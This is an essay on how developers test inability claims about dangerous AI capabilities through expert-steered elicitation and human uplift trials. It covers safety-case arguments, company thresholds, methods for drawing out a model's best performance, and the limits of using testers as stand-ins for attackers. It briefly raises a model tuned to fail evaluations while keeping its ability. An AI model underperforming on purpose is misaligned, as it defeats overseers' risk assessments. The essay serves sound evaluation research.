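# Expert-steered capability elicitation and controlled uplift trials as evidence that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

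## What an inability claim says and the two ways of testing it

An inability claim is the claim that an AI model is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to cause, or help people cause, a stated harm. Companies that build the most capable models make such claims, openly or by implication, when they test a model for its use in biological weapons or cyberattacks, find too little capability to cause concern, and release it. Two kinds of test give direct evidence about whether such a claim is true. In expert-steered elicitation, subject experts guide the model while it works to try to get its best performance. In an uplift trial, researchers give the model to some people and withhold it from others, then compare how the two groups perform. Most of the evidence from both kinds of test comes from biology.

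### Safety cases and inability arguments

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a capability comes from an older practice, the safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a structured set of reasons for believing that a system will probably not do serious harm in the setting where it will run. The developer writes it, and someone else, such as a regulator, judges it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Besides presenting test results, the developer has to explain in writing why they support the conclusion, which gives critics a specific step to challenge.

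Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on its use. In a control argument, the developer relies on monitoring and other barriers around a model that might be dangerous without them. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer presents evidence that the model behaves well even where it could do harm. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of a credible AI adviser. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments and to rely on them less as models improved.

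The standard inability argument starts with a red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, listing the ways somebody could use the model to cause the harm. Trying these out would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. The team then does what it can to make the model succeed, including fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the task done well. If the model still fails, the developer argues that it lacks the dangerous capability.

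That last step assumes that fine-tuning brings out what the model can do, that the model will not gain the ability later while people are using it, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding ways to misuse the model. Clymer and colleagues single out the third assumption as hard to justify, because an attacker may wrap the model in better software than the testers thought of. They propose a margin of safety, in which the developer shows that the model fails even at much easier versions of the task.

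*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to cyberattacks. The template's top-level claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Under that claim, the developer names an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert looking for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, in this case capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player has to find a hidden string in a target system. The lowest level is a claim that a reviewer can check, for instance that the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice. Each step down depends on a further claim, such as that the exercises resemble real attacks. The template also lists "defeaters", the ways in which a step could fail. For example, testers under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly.

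The two papers differ on whether the limit on risk should be a number. Clymer and colleagues would have the developer bring the probability of catastrophe below a set limit, such as 0.1%. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative limit because, they argue, nobody can yet rigorously derive such a probability from test scores. They seem right about that, but it means they have to define the limit with words like "unacceptable" instead of a number.

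Goemans and colleagues define inability as holding "even absent any safeguards". A model that refuses to answer a question about weapons may still be able to answer it, so a refusal is not evidence of inability. Testers therefore often use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's danger thresholds, calls for testing a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals" and notes that this may require a separate variant of the model.

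### Three different claims

"The model cannot help someone do this" can mean at least three things. A harmless task makes the differences easier to see, so suppose the job is to get a fishing boat's dead diesel engine running again.

An absolute inability claim is that nobody in a stated class of actors could complete the task using the model. Here, the claim would be that no one without mechanical training could get the engine running with the model's help.

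A marginal inability claim is that access to the model raises an actor's chance of success by at most a stated amount over a stated comparator, which is whatever people may use instead of the model. One such claim is that a beginner with the model is at most five percentage points more likely to get the engine running than a beginner with the internet alone.

A substitution claim is that the model cannot replace scarce human expertise. For example, if a beginner with the model does not do as well as a trained mechanic, a boatyard still has to hire a mechanic.

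Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose 24% of beginners succeed with the internet, 36% succeed with the model, and 90% of mechanics succeed without either. The absolute claim is false, and would be false even if the model did not exist. The marginal claim is also false, because the model raises beginners' success rate by 12 percentage points. The substitution claim is true by a wide margin. Someone who reported only that beginners with the model still fall far short of mechanics would be telling the truth, but a reader could easily mistake this for a much stronger assurance.

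All three depend on who the actor is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height, and an actor's skills, money and materials to the rungs already in place on a ladder up to it. A model may supply the one rung a well-equipped laboratory is missing and still leave a novice far below the gate. The absolute claim is the most sensitive to the choice of actor. If the class of actors includes people who could cause the harm unaided, the claim is false regardless of what the model can do. For those people, only a marginal claim is worth testing.

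The literature does not always use these terms this way. When Goemans and colleagues write that a system "cannot uplift" a technical non-expert, they mean that it cannot raise that person to the level of an apprentice, the next tier of attacker. This is a substitution claim even though it uses the word "uplift", and a non-expert could improve a good deal without counting as uplifted.

### The thresholds that companies use

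In practice, developers make inability claims against thresholds in their own published frameworks. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that these thresholds have converged on "non-expert uplift" in biology, but they differ more than that phrase suggests. The wording below comes from OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons are also called CB-1 and CB-2, as in the online summary *CB Threat Models*.

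| Threshold | Key words | Actor | Comparator | Main claim that a developer denies crossing it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | "significantly help" | People with a basic technical background | None stated | Marginal |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Substitution |
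| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Novices with relevant basic training | Tools available in 2021 | Marginal |
| OpenAI, Critical | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | An expert, or the model with tools and no human | None stated | Absolute |
| Google, uplift level 1 | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Marginal |

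The last column is a simplification, because most of these thresholds mix the claims. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons contains all three. It is mainly a substitution claim, that the model takes the place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists ("hundreds", according to the policy). But it also depends on whether the team could carry the whole project through from design to use, which is an absolute claim, and whether the team would otherwise have had to recruit such a specialist, which is a marginal claim. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, not a group of novices.

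According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of company policies, the threshold centred on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" until May 2026, when Anthropic adopted this wording in what it calls a clarification. Anthropic (2026) gives the purpose in its version history as "to better track the threat model of concern". Judged against the three claims, the change looks larger than a clarification, because a model that saved a moderately resourced expert-backed team months of work might well have met the older description but not the newer one.

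The comparators matter as much as the verbs. OpenAI and Google both measure uplift against a world more or less without chatbots, so a comparison group with only the internet is a fair stand-in. For novel weapons, Anthropic's comparator includes the models of 2023. Since a 2023 model is presumably of some help, a trial against the internet alone would tend to find more uplift than a trial using Anthropic's comparator. We can't tell from an uplift figure whether a model has crossed any of these thresholds unless we know the comparator.

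The thresholds mostly don't specify how much help counts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, points out that OpenAI's High threshold could refer to 0.01% of novices or to all of them. Words like "significantly" and "meaningful" let a developer reach either verdict on the same data. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework, so OpenAI's wording may also change soon.

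Inability claims also get less formal scrutiny than their importance would suggest. Google requires a safety case when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. If testing indicates that the model has reached none of these levels, Google deems the risk acceptable without a safety case. The inability argument then exists only in the reasoning behind the tests. Goemans and colleagues wanted to improve on this by writing the argument out.

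OpenAI's recent history in cybersecurity shows that a developer can no longer make an inability claim once it cannot rule out the capability, even if no one has yet established it. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that the model did meet the threshold. The case for releasing Astra had to rest on safeguards from 7 August onwards, because OpenAI could no longer claim inability.

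### The master mechanic and the fifty beginners

Suppose now that a developer wants to know whether its model can help people repair that diesel engine.

In expert-steered elicitation, an expert guides the model through the task. To test whether a model can help a beginner repair an engine, for example, a master mechanic could describe the fault in the relevant terms, point out when the model's diagnosis cannot be right, ask for several repair plans, choose the most promising and help the model continue when it gets stuck. Somebody then follows the plan and tries to start the engine. The reasoning is that if the model cannot produce a working plan with expert guidance, it is unlikely to produce one for a beginner. A success is harder to interpret, because it may be partly due to the mechanic's skill.

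Or the developer could run an uplift trial, recruiting fifty beginners and randomly assigning twenty-five to use the model and the internet and twenty-five to use the internet only. Everyone gets the same engine and the same number of days, and then the researchers count the engines that run. If nine run in the model group and six in the other, the estimated gain is three engines in twenty-five, or twelve percentage points, though with groups this small, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. The beginners may ask poor questions or give up early, and that is part of what the trial measures.

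Goemans and colleagues allowed for both approaches in their template, alongside fully automated tests. They worked through automated testing with human oversight, which is similar to expert steering in that an evaluator may offer hints. They did not work through human uplift experiments because these are expensive and methodologically hard, but they warned that an inability case loses credibility without reliable data from them. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) make the same point about red teaming in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They argue that red teaming tends to stop once harmful content appears and rarely checks what a motivated person could have done with a search engine.

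### Notation

A little notation makes it possible to state exactly what each method estimates.

- Y(u,m) is the chance that user u succeeds at the task with model m.
- Y(u,0) is the chance that the same user succeeds without the model, using only the comparator.
- Uplift is the difference, Y(u,m) − Y(u,0).
- C, the performance ceiling, is the highest value of Y(u,m) over all users and all methods of using the model that are realistically available.

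The absolute claim is then that Y(u,m) stays close to zero for every user in the stated class, whatever method they use. The marginal claim is that Y(u,m) − Y(u,0) is at most a stated amount. The substitution claim, which compares two different people, is that Y(novice,m) is lower than Y(expert,0).

Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio rather than a difference, dividing the performance of people with the model by that of people without it. For the fifty beginners, the ratio is 36% divided by 24%, or 1.5. The choice of measure matters most when success is rare. A rise from 1% to 5% can look trivial as a difference of four percentage points, but it is a fivefold increase, which is serious if success means a catastrophe. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new capability.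 The difference is always finite, and it gives the number of extra successes per hundred people who try.

A trial estimates the average uplift across its participants. An average of twelve percentage points could mean that every beginner's chance of success rose by twelve points, or that twelve in a hundred went from certain failure to certain success while the rest gained nothing. This distinction matters much more for building weapons than for building boats, because the few people who become able to build a weapon may be the only ones of interest.

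Expert steering is meant to estimate C, the model's ceiling. Uplift cannot exceed this ceiling for any user, so a C near zero would mean that no user gets much uplift. But testers never observe C. They observe only the best result they managed to get, which OpenAI describes as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that no amount of such testing can establish an upper bound on what a model can do, though they grant that for misuse the testers need only outdo the attackers. The words "all users" can also mislead, because the master mechanic could repair the engine without a model, so Y(u,m) is high when she is the user, however poor the model is. Her session yields an estimate of the model's ceiling only to the extent that the repair plan came from the model.

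## How experts push a model towards its best performance

How well expert-steered elicitation works depends on the effort put into it. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published some of the most detailed instructions for making that effort. It wrote them for tests in which an agent, meaning a model that uses tools to work through a task, gets no human help, so an expert-steered test has to add some steps. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

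### Preparing the model, the experts and the task

The team begins by choosing which version of the model to test. METR classes an ethical refusal as a "spurious" failure, because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove it. The team therefore uses a helpful-only model if it can get one, and if there are several, it uses whichever performs best.

METR gives three reasons for trying to draw out a model's best performance instead of testing the model as supplied. Someone who steals the model or works at the company could modify it. Once many people use the model, some may find prompts that the testers missed. And an outside evaluator may suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail these particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to hide if the evaluator actively tries to bring that ability out.

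The team next sets up the model's tools and the agent software, which gives the model its task, carries out its commands and shows it the results. METR's minimum is room to reason step by step, a command line, and a way to handle tasks too long for the model to take in at once. The team tunes this set-up on practice tasks rather than the real test tasks, because otherwise the software might work only on the test.

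The experts need to know both the subject and how to get good work out of a model, and some people have only one of these skills. A biologist who has never used an agent may get less from one than a weaker biologist who uses one every day. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that attackers likewise differ in their ability to apply elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power.

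The task must be one the expert could not finish alone in the time allowed, or a success would be weak evidence of the model's ability. The time limit depends partly on money. In its 2024 protocol for testing autonomous agents, METR recommended a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. When an expert takes part, the expert's attention is the scarcer resource. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave each participant eight hours of "active human time", which can be spread over a longer period because an agent can keep working while its user does something else.

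### What the expert does during the session

An expert can frame the question, split the task, catch errors, choose among outputs and help a stuck agent continue. These kinds of help differ considerably in how much of the answer comes from the expert.

Framing means putting the problem in a form that the model can handle. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) describes a clear example. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro to find the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes, the model wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. Lupsasca then opened a new session and first asked about the same equation in flat space, without the black hole, which the model solved in about ten minutes. He repeated the original question word for word, and the model answered correctly after eighteen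 minutes.

Lupsasca had given the model an easier problem to do first, but no part of the answer. However, he had already found the symmetries, in work the model had no access to, so he knew the first answer was wrong and had a good idea which easier problem would help. Someone who didn't know the answer might have accepted the model's first answer and stopped. He also reports only one attempt without the easier problem, and a second might have succeeded by luck.

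Splitting the task helps because errors accumulate over a long piece of work. If a job has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will get through all ten about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). If an expert checks every step and has the model retry once after a failure, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole job about 66% of the time. This generously assumes that the expert spots every mistake and that the second try is independent of the first. *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (2025) describes a real case in which a mathematician and an AI system worked out a proof together, and lists splitting the problem, supervising the process and correcting errors among the dimensions of such a collaboration.

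Correcting an error can put much more of the expert's own knowledge into the result. *Position* (2026), an analysis of scientists working with AI agents, discusses another of the GPT-5 cases, in which a physicist used the model to build a simplified simulation of burning fusion fuel. The model turned his idea into a working program, but he had to adjust the starting conditions and other settings by hand before the simulation did anything physically interesting. He also had to watch for what *Position* calls "premature confidence", so the model can't be credited with the whole simulation.

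An expert who chooses among a model's outputs adds very little content but can greatly raise the chance of success. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An expert who can recognise a right answer will therefore succeed about 64% of the time, compared with 5% for someone who picks at random.

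Unblocking requires the least expertise. Agents sometimes do half the task and suggest that someone else finish it, or wait for permission that nobody will give. METR counts both as spurious failures. Its test is whether an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could notice and correct the failure.

That test is also where expert steering departs from METR's rules. METR wants evaluators to fix spurious failures even during the final test, either by patching them or by counting the run as a success. It wants them to leave "real" failures alone once they have made an honest effort on the practice tasks. Real failures include knowing too little about a technical topic and reasoning wrongly about a tricky concept, both of which an expert in the session would correct. For failures in between, where a fix that works on one kind of task might cause trouble on another, METR lets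 the evaluator decide, within limits.

An expert-steered result can therefore be better than any result METR would credit to the model under its procedure. It should count only if the attacker in question could have made the same corrections.

### Keeping, scoring and recording the attempts

For a claim about the performance ceiling, the team keeps the best attempt, but it also has to report how many attempts it made, because one success in forty is less useful to an attacker who can't tell which one succeeded. If testers want a success rate instead, METR has them average repeated runs. To be 95% confident that a model is below some threshold, they must keep repeating the tasks until the whole 95% confidence interval is below it, with a correction for stopping early. Otherwise they must treat the model as above the threshold. Very uneven scores are a warning sign. METR gives the example of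 a model scoring 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale, which could come from an ambiguous task, a crash or a lucky guess.

The team should set the scoring rules before it sees any results, because the rules can change the results substantially. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR used different rules to produce three estimates of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured in human working time. The estimate exceeded 270 hours when METR counted a disputed kind of run as a success. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

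METR also asks evaluators to read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and write down why. The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally a second team tries to prove them wrong. I think this is the best idea in the guidelines, because it lets another group check whether the evaluators tried hard.

The last step is to record what the human supplied. Bubeck and colleagues published their conversations with GPT-5 where they could and described the human input in each case. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) offers a simpler option, a five-level scale from research with no AI to fully autonomous research. At the third level, the human describes a task, reviews each output and assigns the next one.

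A level on that scale is too coarse to support an inability claim. A reviewer who writes "this is wrong, try again" and one who explains the mistake and how to fix it could both be at the third level, though only the second reviewer has given the model part of the answer. A more useful log would list every message, the kind of steering it contained and any fact or idea in it that the model had not already produced. Another team could then rerun the session without those hints and see how much of the result the model still produced.

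### The expert as attacker, helper and judge

The people in these tests do three different jobs, and testers often give all three to the same person.

When an expert stands in for an attacker, the expert should have the same skill, time and money as the actor named in the claim. A professor would be a poor stand-in for the novice in OpenAI's High threshold.

Someone who helps the agent has a different purpose, to find out how good the model's work can get. The professor is the right choice for this role, and so is anyone else who might get better work from the model.

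A judge decides whether the output would work. Ideally, the judge has had no part in producing it, because someone who has spent three days coaxing a plan out of a model may well mark it generously. If the helper judges the output during the session, the model can also use each "no, that won't work" as feedback, which an attacker without the expertise couldn't provide.

These jobs can be separated. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which one AI model wrote a proof and another translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The human acted "as verifier rather than creator", and Lean provided the final guarantee of correctness. Biology has no comparable check, so either another expert has to grade the plan against a marking scheme or someone has to test it in the laboratory. Laboratory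 experiments are slow and can fail for reasons unrelated to the plan.

### Expert steering compared with prompts, software and training

In most elicitation, testers write better prompts, improve the agent software or train the model further, and then let the model work without an expert in the session.

In 2024, METR made an early attempt to measure how much such work improves a model's performance. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. The model succeeded 5% of the time before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and 30% afterwards. METR then added better tools and had the agent propose eight actions at every step, from which a second model, trained on human ratings, picked the best. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, though this gain was not statistically significant. METR took the results as tentative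 evidence that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. It also warned that it had tried only some of the obvious techniques and had lacked full access to the model.

More recent results are less reassuring. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five current models with three kinds of agent software on general research tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7, the choice of software changed accuracy on the harder tasks by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest software also had a slightly different set of tools, and Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have narrowed the gap if left on. Still, the data did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend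 less on the software around them.

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write the software for a weaker one. The weaker model's average accuracy on four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals rose from 0.49 to 0.91, with no further training. Much of the gain came from moving the reasoning out of the model and into ordinary code, so the higher score partly reflects the code rather than the model's own ability. That distinction may not matter for an attacker who could get the same software.

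Testers can repeat automated elicitation thousands of times under the same conditions. Results from expert sessions can depend on small details of wording and be hard to reproduce, as Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge. But automated methods generally need practice tasks with known answers. For example, Qian and colleagues gave the strong models 5% of the test questions, with answers, to improve their software on. For many harmful tasks, no safe set of answers exists, and nobody should create one. An expert can steer the model without known answers by judging what looks promising.

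Expert help and computing power can also partly substitute for each other. In another of the GPT-5 cases, Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent mathematics paper and asked for a better result. The paper proved that a property of a standard optimisation method holds for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the function being optimised can bend. The model extended this to 1.5/L, short of the best possible 1.75/L. OpenAI's internal models, which could think for hours, reached 1.75/L without being given the paper. A team that can't afford more expert time may do nearly as well by letting the model work for longer, at least in mathematics.

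Current official practice covers the automated side of elicitation better than the human side. AISI's checklist for its own teams includes setting a baseline, running a pilot, fixing glaring failures and trying every prompting technique that might help. The teams report both failed and successful attempts. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. The techniques it lists are better prompts, tools, multiple answers, agent software and groups of models that criticise each other, all of which a team can automate. It treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as "evolving norms".

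METR has begun to measure how people and models perform together. In its November pilot, researchers used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a model-training script run faster. METR found that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show what either adds over working without AI. For its June progress report, METR (2026) also drew on information from AI companies about how they use agents. This information is useful because employees who work with a model every day may have learned ways to steer it that a visiting expert would not discover in a week.

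In some fields, experts may soon have little to add. In the same June report, METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. An expert who is less capable than the model could make the result worse by overruling it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. This work was not a test of dangerous capabilities, but it is the most striking example so far of what a model can do with the right person guiding it.

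*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's own account, which divides the credit fairly clearly. Alpöge says he set the direction. He had the two of them combining two quite different ideas that worked in a toy setting (a much simpler problem), and he "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting". From then on he mostly describes being amazed, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

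Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the argument descends from an older proof of a related statement, which uses polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. Claude proposed imitating this vanishing with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and suggested the chain's length. Alpöge says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

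This steering is mainly framing, and it resembles Lupsasca's warm-up problem on a far larger scale. Alpöge did not fully understand the proof, so he could not have judged it himself. Lean verified it, and several independently written checkers also accepted it.

The case also differs from the master mechanic's, because the mechanic could have repaired the engine without a model. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the model could not have proved it alone either, and that the proof required extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician who also knew AI well.

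An earlier attempt gives his view some support. In August, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis and then, according to MindStudio's summary of the company's account, mostly sent it encouragement. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that it produced a new result about the zeta function, which is central to the problem. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician then examined the work. Unblocking alone thus led to a publishable result, and Claude found the whole proof in the attempt that had expert framing. The comparison is heavily confounded, because the attempts were three months apart, the model may have improved in between, and Alpöge's timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

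An uplift trial on the same problem might give a few hundred ordinary users Claude and a few hundred others only the internet, with a week for everyone. Almost certainly nobody in either group would prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the measured uplift would be zero. That estimate would be correct for those users but would greatly underestimate the performance ceiling. Recruiting professional mathematicians might not have helped much, because few of them would have had Alpöge's idea, and his timeline runs for nearly six weeks. Forecasters didn't anticipate the result either, and a week before the announcement they still expected a proof in about 2035.

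I wouldn't assume that the gap is equally large in biology. Alpöge and Claude could use Lean to check for certain whether their proof worked, which took little effort compared with a laboratory experiment. The agents that METR studied did best when progress was easy to verify and were significantly weaker on tasks that required strategic judgement. Alpöge also worked at the company that makes the model, and an attacker would be unlikely to have the same access or support.

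## What it proves when experts cannot make the model succeed

Alpöge's proof showed conclusively what Claude could do when he used it. A developer claiming that a model lacks a capability usually has the opposite result, where experts worked with the model for days or weeks and failed. To infer from this that attackers would also fail, the developer must rely on several premises, any of which could be false.

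### The stand-in argument

The argument goes like this:

1. The testers are at least as able as the attackers they stand for.
2. The testers had at least as much time, and tools at least as good.
3. The testers tried in earnest.
4. The testers failed.
5. Therefore the attackers would fail too.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, calls this method human-bounding elicitation. The developer assembles a team at least as dangerous as the people it is worried about, and treats the team's best result with the model as an upper limit on what those people could achieve. As long as the model and its surroundings stay fixed, judging that limit only requires comparing the two groups' labour and skill. The essay's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors. They probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try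 to misuse the model, and each of them is probably more skilled.

The argument has two parts. The claim that Y(attacker,m) is no higher than Y(tester,m) rests on premises 1 to 3, and the claim that Y(tester,m) is close to zero rests on the testers' failures. A single failed attempt by a brilliant team gives good support for the first claim but very little for the second. Failed attempts by thirty undergraduates may give good support for the second but very little for the first.

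OpenAI made an argument of this kind in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained the model as an attacker might, by trial and error. They trained it with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats, and separately on capture-the-flag cybersecurity exercises. The resulting models were still weaker than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold in both fields. OpenAI concluded in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the model did not reach High even after training with its "field-leading" methods.

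These testers changed the model instead of steering it, but the same reasoning applies. The premise about tools was unusually well supported on the day of release, because very few attackers could train a model as well as OpenAI could. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

### Comparing the testers with the attackers

Nobody can check the first premise until the developer says who the attackers are. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that several describe no attacker. For biological and similar weapons, Amazon's policy describes the attacker only as "a non-subject matter expert". The most specific description, in a 2024 policy by the coding company Magic, is of a talented computer science undergraduate with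 three months and $1 million to spend on computing.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they give reasons to believe their elicitation matches what attackers would do. One framework earned 75% for acknowledging the need for this match and listing some methods, though the review called for more detail on which methods each kind of attacker would use.

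Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Comparing testers with attackers on all six is harder than comparing only their labour and skill, because testers can be ahead on some attributes and behind on others. A virology professor with two days knows far more than a group of recent graduates with a year, but the graduates may be better at using agents and can make many more attempts. Strictly, the stand-in argument works only if the testers are level or ahead on everything that matters. Otherwise the developer has to argue that the professor's knowledge makes up for having less time.

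An expert's skill with models is easy to overlook. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires companies that sign it to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers. It also requires testing teams to combine technical expertise with subject knowledge, and suggests qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field. But a PhD in virology isn't evidence of skill with agents. A company could meet the requirement by hiring a virologist and an engineer, but they would need to work in the same session. If the virologist writes the questions and the engineer runs them days later, neither can use the other's knowledge to correct the model.

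The argument is weakest when the attacker is a state. Goemans and colleagues scale the effort required of testers to the attacker, so a modest attempt may be enough when attackers are unsophisticated. They also point out that a state may hold data that testers cannot get, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities, and could use it to train the model better than any tester did. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, whose abilities are secret and therefore hard to compare. They add that a state may have less use for the model unless the model offers abilities that people lack or makes an attack much cheaper.

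It is difficult for outsiders to tell how hard the testers tried. A contractor paid by the day has little reason to keep trying after a discouraging week, while an attacker may be obsessed. Some experts may also hold back because they would rather not see a working plan for a weapon. A large bonus for success would help motivate the contractor but would not help with this reluctance.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes a check on both the testers' effort and their ability. The developer runs the same procedure on a positive control, a model that certainly has the capability. If the testers can't make that model succeed either, their failure with the new model doesn't show that it lacks the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed with them. For biological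 weapons, the check would have to use a harmless task of similar difficulty. The check would be stronger if the testers did not know which of the two models they had.

### Hours against months

The EU code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. In a separate passage on protecting models from theft, it describes a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The passages concern different dangers, but comparing them gives a sense of scale. Five testers working for 20 days would put in 100 working days, while ten attackers working for three months would put in about 600.

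Redwood Research's 100 contractors would come out far ahead in this comparison, with 2,000 working days in the same 20-day period. But labour and calendar time are not interchangeable. A hundred people with a month can explore many more ideas than one person with a year, but they have time for only a few rounds of trying a step, waiting for it to fail, describing the failure to the model and trying again. This matters most in subjects like biology, where one round may take weeks.

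More time also allows more attempts. Testers often report pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists it among the scores developers report for weapons-related tests. Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 is closer to the number of attempts an attacker could make. If a model succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, pass@5 is about 10% and pass@100 is about 87%. The extra attempts mainly help an attacker who can recognise a success.

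A developer can't give its testers a year for every model, but it can report how the team's best result changed over the testing period. Goemans and colleagues propose that testers continue until they no longer see easily fixed failures and further effort brings diminishing returns. If the best result stopped improving on the fourth day out of twenty, a few more months would probably not have changed much. If it was still improving on the last day, the testers stopped too early to show what someone with more time could achieve.

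### Better tools and different versions of the model

The tools premise can hold on the day of the test and fail a few months later. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. In the first published test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. With new agent software from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Anyone relying on the first test would have underestimated what attackers could do once they had software like Naptime's.

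Redwood Research concedes that no red team can substitute for the whole machine learning research community. But it argues that lone attackers don't have the whole community working for them either and depend on published methods. Testers can read those methods too, so they will keep up if the developer repeats the test as the methods improve. This seems right for lone attackers, provided that the developer does repeat the test and can still withdraw or restrict the model if the result changes.

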